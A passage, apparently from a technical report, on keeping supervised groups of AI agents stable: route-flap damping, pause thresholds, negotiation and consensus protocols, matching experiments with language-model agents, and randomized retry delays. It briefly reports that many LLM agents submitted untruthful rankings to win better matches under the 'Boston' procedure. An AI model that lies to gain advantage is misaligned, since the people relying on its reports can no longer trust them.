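Internet routers use a different kind of pause. Networks announce to neighbouring networks which addresses they can reach, and withdraw the announcement when a link fails. If a faulty link keeps failing and recovering, its route "flaps", and routers elsewhere have to process every change. With *route-flap damping*, a router ignores such a route for a while. *BGP Route Flap Damping* (Villamizar, 1998), the standard that described the method, aimed to do this without delaying the recovery of normally stable routes.

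Mao, Govindan and colleagues (2002), in *Route Flap Damping Exacerbates Internet Routing Convergence*, describe how it works. The router keeps a penalty score for each route from each neighbour. With the default settings on Cisco routers, a withdrawal adds 1,000 points and a change of path adds 500, while the score halves every 15 minutes. If the score passes 2,000, the router suppresses the route, and it uses the route again only once the score has fallen below 750. From a score of $p$, the wait in minutes is

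$$15 \log_2 \frac{p}{750}.$$

Three withdrawals two minutes apart bring the score to about 2,740, which leads to a wait of 28 minutes.

Problems arise when a route fails only once. News that every path to the lost network has gone takes time to spread, so other routers try longer and longer alternatives and announce each one before they withdraw the route. Mao and colleagues work through a case with five routers that are all connected to each other and a sixth connected to only one of them. After a single withdrawal, the sixth router receives three announcements and one withdrawal, and counts these reactions to one failure as four separate faults. Its score reaches almost 2,500, so it suppresses the route for at least 15 minutes, even if the original link recovers almost at once.

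In simulations of a network layout taken from the real internet, this false suppression occurred in 11 of 50 runs. Recovery took 243 seconds on average, compared with 1.7 seconds when the routers didn't use damping. In other layouts, a route could stay suppressed for up to an hour. Shortening the minimum wait between a router's announcements from 30 to 5 seconds raised the average recovery time to 558 seconds, because routers then announced more of the useless alternatives.

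Slides for a 2002 meeting of RIPE, the European network operators' forum, proposed less aggressive settings, such as a higher suppression threshold. Raising it from 2,000 to 4,000, for example, would spare the sixth router. A link that really failed every two minutes would still cross the higher threshold, but at its fifth failure instead of its third, four minutes later. But larger networks could exceed 4,000 after a single failure because they have more alternatives to try.

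Mao and colleagues suggested that a router add to a route's penalty only when its paths switch between getting worse and getting better. After a single failure, each new path is less attractive than the last, while a flapping route goes back and forth. In simulations, this change removed the false suppressions in every layout they tried and still suppressed routes that really flapped.

Restarting can also cause problems. Pei, Massey and Zhang found in simulations that false suppression accounted for only 30 percent of the extra delay after a single flap. Routers also released the route at different times, and each release triggered updates that affected the penalties at other routers. Supervisors that each pause and restart their own agents could disturb one another in the same way.

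### Choosing a threshold and a restart rule

A threshold has to be above anything that happens in ordinary business and low enough for the pause to take effect before serious harm. Let $N$ be the highest ordinary value, $H$ the value at which harm begins, $g$ the loop gain, and $d$ the number of rounds the supervisor needs to stop the agents. The value can overshoot the threshold $T$ by a factor of up to $g$ in the round that crosses it, and then grows for $d$ more rounds. So $T$ must satisfy

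$$N < T < \frac{H}{g^{\,d+1}}.$$

A rate limit and a circuit breaker are much more useful together than apart. For example, if ordinary prices go up to 200 dollars, harm begins at 1,000 dollars and the supervisor needs two rounds to pause the agents, then with a gain of 1.27 the pause threshold can be anywhere from 200 to 488 dollars. With a gain of 2, the upper limit falls to 125 dollars, so no threshold works. But if the supervisor also caps raises at 5 dollars a round, the price can rise by at most 15 dollars before the pause takes effect, so any threshold between 200 and 985 dollars works, whatever the gain.

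The choice of what to count matters as much as the threshold level. A supervisor that counts every message will treat a burst of replies to one event as many events, as the routers did. It should group replies with the message that started them, or count only reversals when it is checking for oscillation.

The supervisor can weaken the magnet effect by gradually tightening a rate limit as the system nears the threshold for a pause. This reduces the difference between acting just before the pause and just after it, so an agent gains less by bringing an order forward.

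As with the booksellers' price, a reset only delays the loop unless something else changes before the restart. The five-second pause in Chicago gave traders time to cancel orders and new buyers time to arrive. A supervisor of AI agents should likewise accept cancellations and new offers during a pause, and may need to change an agent's instructions before letting it continue.

The pause also has to last longer than the loop delay. If deliveries take two weeks and a supervisor stops orders for only one week, the agents start ordering again before they have seen the effect of their earlier orders. The pause should apply to both sides of a market. If buyers are stopped while sellers carry on, shares can trade for a penny, as some did in the 2010 flash crash.

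The threshold for resuming activity should be clearly below the threshold for stopping it. A router that released a route at 1,999 points would suppress it again at the next withdrawal, but one that released it at 750 could tolerate one more. A restart can also cause a burst of calls. If 100 agents refilled their token buckets during the pause, they can send 1,000 calls in the first second, so the supervisor should empty the buckets before letting the agents resume.

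## Which bargaining and consensus rules keep negotiations from escalating?

Agents that restart after a pause with the same instructions will escalate again. A supervisor can prevent this by changing the negotiation rules to forbid escalating moves. Bargaining rules do this by limiting the offers an agent may make, and consensus rules do it by averaging the agents' values or requiring approval before agents act.

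Zlotkin and Rosenschein's *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains* distinguishes the *protocol*, the rules of the negotiation, from each agent's *strategy*, how it chooses moves within those rules. A supervisor can enforce a protocol without understanding the strategies, which is useful when the agents are language models.

### Offers that can move only one way

Rosenschein and Zlotkin's *monotonic concession protocol* is the textbook example of a bargaining rule. *Monotonic Concession Protocols for Multilateral Negotiation* (Endriss, 2006) describes how it works for two agents. In each round, both agents make a proposal at the same time. From the second round on, an agent may either repeat its last proposal or make one the other agent prefers, so it can never withdraw a concession. They reach a deal as soon as one likes the other's proposal at least as much as its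 own. If both refuse to concede in the same round, the talks end without a deal.

Suppose a buyer would pay up to 140 euros for a month of warehouse space, and providing it costs the seller 80. The buyer offers 100, the seller asks for 130, and each concession must be at least 5 euros. The talks end if neither side concedes in a round. Otherwise the 30-euro gap narrows by at least 5 euros each round, so the talks last at most six more rounds.

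Without a minimum concession, the seller could lower the price by 1 euro, then 50 cents, then 25 cents, and never go below 128 euros. Endriss's proof that the talks end assumes a finite number of possible deals. Prices in whole cents satisfy that assumption but still allow 3,000 more rounds. An agent that stops replying would also hold up the talks, so Endriss suggests a deadline after which silence counts as a refusal.

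The protocol doesn't determine who concedes. In a strategy proposed by the economist Frederik Zeuthen, each side compares what it would lose by accepting the other's proposal with what it would lose if the talks failed. If an agent would gain $u$ from its own proposal and $v$ from the other's, its willingness to risk failure is

$$\frac{u-v}{u}.$$

The side with the lower value concedes enough to make the other side's value the lower one. At the start, the buyer would gain 40 euros from its own proposal and 10 from the seller's, so its value is (40 − 10)/40 = 0.75. The seller would gain 50 euros from its own proposal and 20 from the buyer's, so its value is (50 − 20)/50 = 0.60, and it concedes first.

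| Round | Buyer offers | Seller asks | Buyer's willingness to risk failure | Seller's willingness to risk failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 130 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 100 | 115 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 110 | 115 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 110 | 110 | deal | deal |

At 110 euros, each side gains 30. The product of the two gains, 900, is the highest any price could give, and Endriss notes that two agents who follow Zeuthen's strategy always reach a deal that maximizes this product.

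However, the protocol would not have stopped the two warehouse agents that kept outbidding each other, because every higher bid is better for the seller and so counts as a concession. Rival bidders need a different rule, such as a sealed auction in which each agent bids once without seeing the other's bid. An agent told to stay 10 percent above its rival's latest bid could not follow that instruction in a sealed auction.

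Monotonic concession can also prevent good deals. If the buyer and seller both hold firm in the second round, the talks fail, even though any price between 80 and 140 would have left both better off. Endriss cites an objection by Winoto and colleagues that the value of a deal can change during the talks, for instance when the goods are perishable. If the seller's costs rise to 120 after it has asked for 115, it can't raise its price. A supervisor could allow a fresh start when costs change, but an agent that could restart whenever it liked could escalate again.

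An agent can exploit Zeuthen's strategy in the last round. Suppose the smallest concession is 10 euros, and the buyer proposes 105 while the seller proposes 115. Both are equally willing to risk failure, so under the strategy both should concede. They would swap proposals and toss a coin to set the price, for an average gain of 30 euros each. But if the buyer expects the seller to concede, it can hold at 105 and gain 35. The seller can reason the same way, and if both hold firm they get nothing. Endriss explains that choosing at random between conceding and holding firm removes the incentive to deviate, but some deals will fail. With these numbers, each side should hold firm one time in six, so the talks would fail about one time in 36.

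An agent can also gain by lying, because Zeuthen's strategy requires each side to know what the other would gain. A buyer whose real limit is 140 euros gets the space for 100 if it convinces the seller that its limit is 120. If the seller also lies and says its costs are 125, no price seems acceptable to both, and they miss a deal worth 60 euros.

### More than two parties

With three or more agents, the protocol needs a new definition of a concession, because a proposal that is better for one opponent may be worse for another. Endriss compares seven definitions. Under the loosest, a "weak" concession, an agent's new proposal only has to be better for one other agent than its previous one. Suppose three firms share a loading bay, and the first keeps switching between offering the morning slot to the second and offering it to the third. Each new proposal is better for one of them, so it counts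 as a concession, and the talks can go on forever.

A stricter definition can cause a deadlock, in which no agent can make a legal concession even if it is willing to give way. The table shows which definitions avoid each problem, and whether the other agents can check that a concession is genuine.

| The new proposal must | Talks always end | No deadlock | Others can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| be better for at least one other agent | no | yes | if they share information |
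| be better for every other agent | yes | no | yes |
| be better for at least one and worse for none | yes | unknown | if they share information |
| raise the others' total gain | yes | yes | no |
| raise the product of the others' gains | yes | only if every deal gives everyone some gain | no |
| raise the gain of the worst-off other agent | yes | no | no |
| be worse for the agent that proposes it | yes | yes | no |

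The 2006 paper gave an example of a deadlock under that definition, but Endriss withdrew it in *Errata* after noticing that one of the agents could still make a legal concession. Whether a deadlock is possible there is an open problem, so the answer is given as "unknown".

No definition in the table satisfies all three conditions. Raising the others' total gain comes close, but no single agent can check it, because each knows only its own gain. A supervisor could add up the gains if every agent reported its own honestly. It could then use a simpler method that Endriss describes, in which each agent makes a single proposal and the proposal with the highest product of gains wins. This method takes only one round, so it has no feedback loop that could escalate.

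Mohammad, in *Tackling the Protocol Problem in Automated Negotiation*, divides recent research into work on strategies for simple alternating offers and work on mechanisms that need a trusted third party. A supervisor is an obvious candidate for the third party, which would give it a much larger role. But Zlotkin and Rosenschein propose five criteria for judging negotiation rules, and one is that the rules should preferably work without a central decision maker, which could become a bottleneck or bring down the whole system if it failed.

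The computation need not be a bottleneck. *A Multi-Agent Consensus Protocol for Stable Software Remodularization* (2026) uses monotonic concession to regroup the modules of a computer program. At each step it considers moving each module to each of the other groups and picks the concession that gives up the least. A step took 1.24 seconds on average for a system with 113 modules. But the modules don't belong to rival firms, so this doesn't test whether agents would exploit the rule.

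### Averaging towards a common value

Sometimes agents need to agree on a number and have no reason to haggle over it. For example, several agents that order from one supplier might need a common order rate. In *averaging consensus*, each agent continually adjusts its own value $x_i$ towards the values of the agents it is connected to:

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = \sum_{j} \left[x_j(t-\tau) - x_i(t-\tau)\right],$$

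where the sum runs over agent $i$'s connections and $\tau$ is the loop delay. Each pair of connected agents moves by equal amounts in opposite directions, so the total stays the same. If the agents settle, they therefore settle at the average of their starting values.

Whether they settle depends on the delay and on the network's *Laplacian matrix*. This matrix has each agent's number of connections on the diagonal and −1 for every connected pair. Its eigenvalues are the rates at which different patterns of disagreement would fade if there were no delay. With a delay, a pattern $y$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$ follows

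$$\frac{dy}{dt} = -\lambda\, y(t-\tau).$$

At the border between settling and growing, the pattern swings forever at a constant size. The swing $y = \cos(\lambda t)$ satisfies the equation when the delay is a quarter of its period, which is $\pi/(2\lambda)$. The pattern with the largest eigenvalue reaches this border first, so the group settles only if

$$\tau < \frac{\pi}{2\lambda_{\max}}.$$

The control theorists Olfati-Saber and Murray published this limit in 2004. The formula for two nations in an arms race that respond to old information has the same form, with $a + k$ in place of $\lambda_{\max}$.

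If every agent is connected to every other, $\lambda_{\max}$ equals the number of agents $n$, and the limit is $\pi/(2n)$. The table compares this with a ring, in which each agent is connected to only two others. Times are in the units used in the equation, such as minutes.

| Group | Longest delay it can tolerate | Time for the slowest disagreement to halve without delay |
|---|---|---|
| 10 agents, all connected | 0.16 | 0.07 |
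| 10 agents in a ring | 0.39 | 1.8 |
| 100 agents, all connected | 0.016 | 0.007 |
| 100 agents in a ring | 0.39 | 176 |

More connections help the group agree faster but make it less tolerant of delay. A designer can avoid the worst of this trade-off by making each adjustment smaller, because the danger comes from the combined strength of the corrections, as it did with the shared queue. If all agents are connected and each divides its adjustments by $n$, the delay limit becomes $\pi/2$, or about 1.57, for a group of any size, and the slowest disagreement halves in 0.69 units of time.

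As with the arming nations, the limit disappears if each agent compares the others' old values with its own current one.

Averaging does not protect against an agent with its own agenda. If one agent always reports 500 orders an hour, the others will gradually move to 500. A supervisor should therefore use averaging only for agents with a common interest, or enforce each adjustment itself.

### Approval before action

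An *m-of-n rule* allows an action only if at least $m$ of $n$ reviewers approve it. With five reviewers, a majority rule is 3-of-5 and a unanimity rule is 5-of-5. Suppose each reviewer wrongly approves 10 percent of harmful actions and wrongly rejects 10 percent of harmless ones. The table shows the group's errors when the reviewers err independently and when a shared influence makes all five give the same answer half the time, which corresponds to an error correlation of 0.5.

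| Rule | Harmful actions approved, independent errors | Harmless actions blocked, independent errors | Harmful actions approved, correlation 0.5 | Harmless actions blocked, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.9% | 0.9% | 5.4% | 5.4% |
| 5-of-5 | 0.001% | 41% | 5.0% | 25% |

A majority vote makes about one-twelfth as many mistakes as a single reviewer if the reviewers' errors are independent, but about half as many if the errors are shared. When errors are shared, requiring a unanimous vote barely reduces harmful approvals further and blocks a quarter of the harmless actions.

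The same problem arises when agents estimate a quantity and the supervisor takes the mean. If each estimate has variance $\sigma^2$ and each pair of errors has correlation $r$, the variance of the mean is

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{1+(n-1)r}{n}.$$

If ten agents' errors have a pairwise correlation of $r = 0.5$, the variance of their average estimate is 0.55 times that of a single estimate, compared with 0.1 times if the errors were independent. Averaging these ten estimates therefore reduces the variance less than averaging two independent ones would. Adding more agents can't bring the ratio below 0.5, because averaging doesn't remove the error they share.

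Agents that use the same language model are likely to share errors. In the beer game, repeated answers from one model mostly contained the same mistake. A supervisor that uses the same model as the agents it checks is likely to share their errors too. Different models, or reviewers with different information, may make more independent mistakes.

Discussion before the vote can create shared errors even among different models. Suppose five reviewers, who would each approve 10 percent of harmful actions on their own, vote in turn, and each later one copies the first vote half the time. A majority then approves 7.6 percent of harmful actions instead of 0.9 percent, because one early mistake spreads. There is some reason to expect copying. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) cites research by Sharma and colleagues, which found that assistants trained on human feedback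 tend to go along with a user's stated beliefs. Agreeing with a user differs from agreeing with another agent, but a supervisor can easily guard against both by collecting all the votes before revealing any.

Even independent reviewers can approve an escalation if they judge each raise separately, so they need to see how far the price has risen since the negotiation began.

Requiring unanimity can also stop a group from acting at all. Albayaydh and Zhao asked three language-model agents to divide five tasks among themselves. All three had to accept exactly the same division within six rounds, and each knew only its own costs. The agents succeeded in one of 24 attempts. Albayaydh and Zhao suspect that the task was too hard for the small model they used, but they kept no transcripts, so the cause is uncertain. They propose trying a majority rule or more rounds next.

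### Free negotiation against designed rules

Two experiments from 2026 compared language-model agents that negotiated freely with agents that followed designed rules. In the larger one, *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026), five agents on one side of a market looked for partners among five on the other. In one scenario, the agents represented job seekers and companies. Every agent knew everyone's preferences.

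In the free negotiations, the agents exchanged messages for up to 30 rounds. The program either paired them at random each round or let the job seekers choose which company to contact. Under the designed rules, each job seeker instead submitted a single ranking of the companies, and a fixed procedure determined the matches. Hoshino and colleagues tested five procedures with two models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, across three scenarios and five sets of preferences, and ran each combination 100 times.

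In *deferred acceptance*, each job seeker applies to its first choice. Each company provisionally keeps the best applicant and rejects the rest, who then apply to their next choice. When everyone reports honestly, the result is "stable" in the matching-theory sense that no job seeker and company would both prefer each other to their assigned partners. Stability in this sense does not imply that a disturbance dies out. But the procedure resembles monotonic concession, because each job seeker only moves down its list and never applies to the same company twice. With five job seekers and five companies, it ends after at most 25 applications.

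Deferred acceptance produced stable matches in at least 86 percent of runs in every setting. Free negotiation with random pairing never did so in more than 60 percent of runs. When the job seekers chose whom to contact, free negotiation produced stable matches in less than 70 percent of runs in most settings, but in 99 or 100 percent of runs in three others.

Another procedure, *random serial dictatorship*, lets job seekers choose in random order. In at least 99 percent of runs, its result was efficient, meaning that no job seeker could have done better without another doing worse. Free negotiation with random pairing produced an efficient result in at most 46 percent of runs.

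Where comparable human data existed, 95 percent of the agents' rankings were truthful under deferred acceptance, a procedure in which job seekers can't gain by lying, compared with about 55 percent for human participants. Lying can help under the "Boston" procedure, where companies accept applicants immediately and for good, and many agents lied and got better partners. A rule that relies on honest reports therefore has to make honesty the best strategy.

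That may not be enough for complicated rules. Under *top trading cycles*, a procedure in which job seekers in effect swap their priority at different companies, Gemini's rankings were mostly only 70 to 90 percent truthful, even though lying could not help there either. Some agents also mentioned the procedures by name in their reasoning, although the prompts had left the names out. They may have drawn on textbook descriptions in their training data, so agents might be less honest under a newly invented rule.

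Hoshino and colleagues' results support replacing a long negotiation with a single submission when the goal is a good match, but they are weaker evidence about escalation. The agents had fixed preferences and no prices to bid up, and the experiment measured the quality of the final matches, not how strongly one message provoked the next.

Albayaydh and Zhao had two agents bargain over two goods, with 100 units of each. The agents preferred different goods, and each valued its preferred good twice as much as the other good. Giving each agent all of its preferred good creates a total value of 400, while splitting both goods evenly creates 300, or 75 percent of the maximum. The agents either talked freely, used a fixed message format, or used that format while a program checked each message before delivery. Each of two Llama models was tested in 30 negotiations per condition, and the exact values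 varied across negotiations.

| Model and condition | Reached a deal | Average value of deals, as share of maximum | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, free talk | 90% | 75% | 10 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fixed format | 100% | 76% | 15 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fixed format with checks | 100% | 78% | 8 points |
| Llama 4 Scout 17B, free talk | 93% | 76% | 9 points |
| Llama 4 Scout 17B, fixed format | 100% | 84% | 7 points |
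| Llama 4 Scout 17B, fixed format with checks | 100% | 83% | 6 points |

The higher rate of deals is mostly due to a measurement error. In an earlier run, a faulty program for detecting acceptances found deals in only 70 percent of the smaller model's free negotiations. After a repair, the figure rose to 90 percent. Albayaydh and Zhao then read the three remaining failures and found that two were also deals, which leaves a difference of about 3 percentage points.

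They consider the reduced variation their most robust result, because adding checks lowered it for both models. But with 30 negotiations per condition, the drop from 7 to 6 points for Llama 4 Scout could easily be due to chance. The drop for the smaller model is large, but it mostly reverses the extra variation that appeared with the fixed format.

The checks were also not designed to catch escalation. They enforced turn order and a fixed deadline, and required an agent to give a reason if it offered itself a worse deal twice in a row. An agent that concedes steadily under monotonic concession would have to give such a reason. The rule guards against agents that give in by mistake, which Albayaydh and Zhao think may be a side effect of training models to be agreeable. To stop escalation, the program would need to reject any offer that was worse for the other side than the previous one.

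In a separate test, three agents bid in a sealed second-price auction, where the winner pays the runner-up's bid. The agent that valued the item most won all 30 auctions with both models. Llama 4 Scout bid its true value of 90 every time, while Llama 3.1 did so only once and otherwise bid between 75 and 100. The difference didn't affect the outcome, because if the runner-up bids its true value of 65, any bid above 65 wins at the same price. But a bid of 75 would lose to a rival that bid its true value of 80, even though the agent would have gained by winning.

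## Why can random delays help when other delays do harm?

A supervisor can also change the timing of agents' actions without changing their offers or orders, for example by making each agent wait a random time before acting. Agents that act on old information tend to overshoot, so a delay can do harm if an agent decides what to do before it waits. If it waits first and then reads the current state, its information is as fresh as it would have been without the wait, and it can see what other agents did in the meantime.

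Suppose a shared queue is 100 jobs too long, and each of 500 agents removes one job if it sees an excess. In the last three rows of the table, each agent waits a random time of up to ten minutes, so about 50 agents finish waiting every minute.

| What the agents do | Jobs removed | Queue afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 500 | 400 too short |
| Wait, then act on the old reading | 500 | 400 too short |
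| Wait, then take a new reading that is current | 100 | on target |
| Wait, then take a new reading that is a minute old | 150 | 50 too short |

In the last row, the agents clear the excess after two minutes, but the readings don't show this until the third minute, and by then another 50 agents have acted. With $N$ agents, a maximum wait of $W$ and a loop delay of $\tau$, roughly $N\tau/W$ agents act too late. If the maximum wait were two minutes, about 250 agents would act too late. The maximum wait therefore has to be much longer than the loop delay.

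Random waits also lower peaks. If 10,000 agents call a service in the same second, the peak is 10,000 calls a second. If random waits spread the same 10,000 calls over 600 seconds, the average is about 17 a second, and the busiest second will probably have about 30.

The lower peak matters most when a high peak causes more calls. Suppose the service can complete only 100 calls a second, and every agent it turns away tries again a second later. The 10,000 agents then make 505,000 calls before the last one succeeds. If their calls are spread over 600 seconds, all 10,000 succeed the first time, although the work takes ten minutes instead of less than two.

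A random wait helps much less when a loop's gain doesn't depend on agents acting at the same time. The two Amazon booksellers already changed their prices hours apart. A few extra hours of random waiting would have slowed the climb, but each round would still have multiplied the price by 1.268.

### How independent senders fall into step

Agents can end up acting together even if nobody starts them at the same moment. In *The Synchronization of Periodic Routing Messages*, Floyd and Jacobson (1994) investigated a case they had seen in 1988 on the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory network. Each router sent a routing message every two minutes. Within hours of a restart after a failure, all of them were sending at the same time.

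In their model, a router sends a message and then sets a timer for the next one. If another router's message arrives while it is still preparing its own, it processes that message too before setting the timer. Suppose each message takes 0.11 seconds to process, and router B's timer runs out while router A is still busy. Both routers now have two messages to process, so they finish together and set their timers at the same moment, forming a cluster.

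A cluster of ten routers spends about a second longer on processing in each round than a single router does, so it drifts later and later until its timing coincides with that of single routers, which then join the cluster. A larger cluster drifts faster and therefore grows faster. A random delay can weaken this positive feedback in the timing.

A cluster loses a router when one timer runs out so early that its router finishes before any of the others start. If each timer varies at random by up to $R$ seconds either way, and a message takes $c$ seconds to process, the chance that a cluster of $i$ routers loses its first member in a given round is about

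$$\left(1-\frac{c}{2R}\right)^i.$$

With 20 routers and $R = c$, the cluster has about a one-in-a-million chance of losing a router in each round, so it loses one about once in four years if a round occurs every two minutes. With $R = 10c$, the chance is 36 percent, so it loses one about every six minutes.

Because the cluster's size is an exponent, the change from independent to synchronised sending is abrupt. Floyd and Jacobson estimated that the change comes at 9 routers when $R$ is 0.11 seconds and at 22 when $R$ is 0.30 seconds. Adding one router near the threshold can turn a network that almost never synchronises into one that almost always does. They caution that their formula explains the abruptness but doesn't predict the exact threshold. A supervisor's test on eight agents might likewise give no indication of how ten would behave.

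They recommend making $R$ at least ten times the processing time, or drawing each interval at random between 0.5 and 1.5 times the normal period. The standard for one routing protocol had already called for a "small random time" but did not specify how small.

A router could instead reset its timer at a fixed moment, regardless of incoming messages. This removes the mechanism that synchronizes routers, but if they all start together after a power failure, they will stay synchronized. Agents that follow the same clock have a similar problem. Floyd and Jacobson mention users who all fetched the latest weather map every hour on the hour, without any feedback between them.

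Agents that run scheduled jobs can each keep their own fixed offset. *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter*, in the Amazon Builders' Library, recommends this because an overload then recurs in the same pattern and engineers can trace it, whereas a fresh random delay each time would make the overload come at random times too. The article adds that averages can hide very short spikes. A supervisor should therefore look at calls per second, since a minute that begins with 1,000 calls in one second can have the same total as a steady minute.

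If a supervisor can assign every agent its own slot, random variation does harm because it gradually disrupts the schedule. *Anonymous sharing is pairwise phase-blind* (2026) simulates recurring jobs that share limited capacity and start out evenly staggered. With eight jobs and a random variation of 1 percent in each cycle, the schedule had a 78 percent chance of still being intact after 10 cycles and a 1 percent chance after 50. Halving the variation raised these figures to 100 and 60 percent. The errors accumulate because each job times its next cycle from the end of its last one, so the supervisor would have to move the jobs back to their slots periodically.

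### Retrying without a stampede

Agents whose calls fail at the same moment are likely to retry at the same moment. The usual first remedy is *exponential backoff*, in which each wait is twice as long as the last. On its own, this spreads the rounds of retries further apart, but the agents still retry together in each round. Redisson's *Exponential Backoff and Jitter in Java* gives an example in which 500 clients retry together after 3 seconds and again after 7.

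*Full jitter* replaces each of these fixed waits with a random one:

1. After its first failure, the agent starts with a maximum wait of, say, 1 second. It doubles this maximum after each further failure.
2. If the result is above a cap, say 20 seconds, it uses the cap.
3. It draws a random time between zero and that maximum and waits that long.
4. It tries again, and gives up after a set number of tries.

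The maximum wait before the fifth retry is 16 seconds. Even if all 500 clients fail every time, on average no more than about 31 make that retry in any one second.

Before retrying, a purchasing agent should check the current price and whether its earlier order went through. As Amazon Builders' Library notes, a call that times out may still have had an effect, so an agent that repeats the call without checking could buy the same goods twice.

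Brooker, in *Exponential Backoff And Jitter*, tested the method for Amazon Web Services in 2015 with simulated programs, not AI agents. In the simulation, many clients start at the same time and try to change the same database row. When their attempts collide, only one succeeds and the others have to try again. If 100 clients stay in step, they need 100 + 99 + … + 1 = 5,050 attempts.

*The default jitter*, a programmer's summary of the simulation, reports that full jitter needed about a third as many requests as retrying without backoff, but took about 2.5 times as long. According to tianpan.co's *the thundering herd behind your 429s* (2026), backoff without jitter did so badly that it had to be left off the comparison charts. The exact ratios are specific to the simulation, in which all the clients compete for a single row. A different number of clients or a different cap would change the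 balance between time and requests.

Brooker later felt a little guilty about popularizing jitter without explaining its limits. In *What is Backoff For?*, Brooker (2022) points out that delaying a request does not remove it. Spreading requests out gets a service through a short spike, but a service that is overloaded for hours needs to receive fewer requests. Backoff reduces the total only if the number of clients is limited and each finishes one request before starting the next. In Brooker's simulation of a long overload with a very large number of clients, backoff had almost no effect on the extra traffic from retries.

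By this test, backing off will reduce calls from an agent that does nothing else until its call succeeds, but not from one that starts a new helper for every task, because each new helper makes its own first attempt. A supervisor would need to limit those first attempts with something like the shared token bucket.

### Random timing with old information

In 1989 Kephart, Hogg and Huberman analysed a model in which random timing alone isn't enough. Many programs choose between two resources, such as two computers. Each program reconsiders its choice at random moments, on average $\alpha$ times a minute, and picks the resource that seems to pay better. The payoff from a resource depends on how many others are using it, and the information about this is $\tau$ minutes old. If $f$ is the fraction of programs using the first resource, it changes at the rate

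$$\frac{df}{dt} = \alpha\left[\rho\big(f(t-\tau)\big) - f(t)\right],$$

where $\rho$ is the probability that a program judges the first resource to be better.

When the delay is short, the fraction of programs using each resource settles. With a longer delay, the fractions can oscillate as programs crowd onto the resource that was empty a while ago, and with some payoffs they vary chaotically. Although each program picks its own random moment to act, the programs still move together because those that decide within the same few minutes see much the same outdated information.

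To see how long a delay the group can tolerate, suppose that near the balance point, one extra percentage point of use makes $g$ percentage points fewer programs prefer that resource. A small deviation $x$ from the balance then follows

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -\alpha x(t) - \alpha g\,x(t-\tau).$$

If $g$ is below 1, the deviation dies out whatever the delay. Otherwise, it dies out only if

$$\tau < \frac{\arccos(-1/g)}{\alpha\sqrt{g^2-1}}.$$

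With $g = 5$ and programs that reconsider once a minute on average, the limit is about 22 seconds. If they reconsider once every ten minutes, the limit rises to about 3.6 minutes, because fewer of them act on the same outdated information. Longer waits help here as they did with the queue, provided each program checks the latest information when its wait ends. But the group also takes longer to respond when one of the resources becomes faster.

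Making the programs less alike also helps. If half of them picked a resource at random, $g$ would fall from 5 to 2.5 and the tolerable delay would rise from 22 to 52 seconds. But those programs would sometimes choose the worse resource, so a designer would want only as many of them as stability requires.

Hogg and Huberman later found a way for the group to find a suitable mixture by itself. They gave the programs different ways of judging the resources and rewarded the types that did well by increasing their share of the population. When most programs rush to the same resource, those that go elsewhere earn more and become more common, which weakens the next rush. In their model, this could turn a nearly uniform, chaotic population into a diverse, stable one. They studied abstract programs with simple rules, so the result doesn't show that such rewards would produce useful diversity among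 agents built on one language model.

### A random delay required by law

In Great Britain, *The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* require electric-vehicle chargers for private use to wait a random time of up to 600 seconds by default, with a new delay chosen each time to the nearest second. Chargers must also support delays of up to 1,800 seconds and allow the maximum to be changed remotely.

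The same regulations encourage off-peak charging and define peak hours as 8 to 11 a.m. and 4 to 10 p.m. on weekdays. Shifting demand out of those hours could create a new peak, because many chargers might start at exactly 10 p.m. *Randomised Delay*, a help page from the charging company Electric Miles, says the random delay prevents such surges at the start of an off-peak period.

If 10,000 chargers that draw 7 kilowatts each all started at 10 p.m., demand would jump by 70 megawatts. With random delays of up to ten minutes, it would rise by about 7 megawatts a minute instead, but it would still be 70 megawatts higher by 10:10 if all the cars were still charging. Charging takes hours, so the delays mostly give the grid time to adjust. Spreading out calls to a service does lower the peak, because each call may finish in a second.

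A charger doesn't need to check the time again after its wait because the off-peak period will last for hours, but an agent that waits ten minutes before accepting a price might find that the price has changed.

The one exception Electric Miles lists is that the owner can override the delay at any time. myenergi's *Smart charge point regulations explained* adds another for chargers that provide demand-side response, a service in which a third party can pause or shift charging when the grid is under strain. This is presumably because the response has to be prompt. Likewise, a supervisor should add random waits to agents' ordinary actions but not to its own order to stop.

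### Tests on language-model agents

No published test seems to compare language-model agents with and without a random delay while keeping everything else the same. Many agents may already use one without their operators noticing, because most official software kits for calling language models recommend full jitter, a type of random delay, by default, according to tianpan.co. The site warns that teams often add their own simple retry loop on top, which can synchronize the agents again.

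The nearest test comes from *HiveMind* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026), which describes a program that sits between a group of agents and the model they call. Agyemang and colleagues had started 11 coding agents at once, and 3 lost their connections and failed. They say all 11 agents would have succeeded if started 5 seconds apart, but they don't report trying this.

HiveMind limits how many calls run at the same time and retries failed calls itself, using exponential backoff with some random jitter. Agyemang and colleagues recreated the incident with mock agents, which made a fixed series of calls to a simulated server without any language model. When they switched off retries, 7 of the 11 agents died, compared with none under the full system. They never switched off the jitter alone, so the result shows that retrying helped but not whether the random timing did. The full system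 lost about 2 of the 11 agents in another test of the same scenario, so small differences between versions mean little.

HiveMind's jitter is also weaker than full jitter. It adds at most the base wait to each doubled wait, so with a base of 1 second, the fifth wait is always between 16 and 17 seconds. Without HiveMind's limit on simultaneous calls, 500 agents that had failed together would still retry within a few seconds of each other. Agyemang and colleagues argue that agents retrying on their own would stampede, but they didn't test this with full jitter.

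*Delayed Verification Destabilizes Multi-Agent LLM Belief* (2026) puts language models in a loop with a delay, but the delay is fixed. Ordinary code calculates a correction from the agents' earlier estimates, and the agents have instructions to follow it. The agents did pass on the delayed correction, but the paper doesn't claim a lasting oscillation. Because the code, not the models, set the strength of the correction, the experiment can't show how agents would respond to old information on their own.

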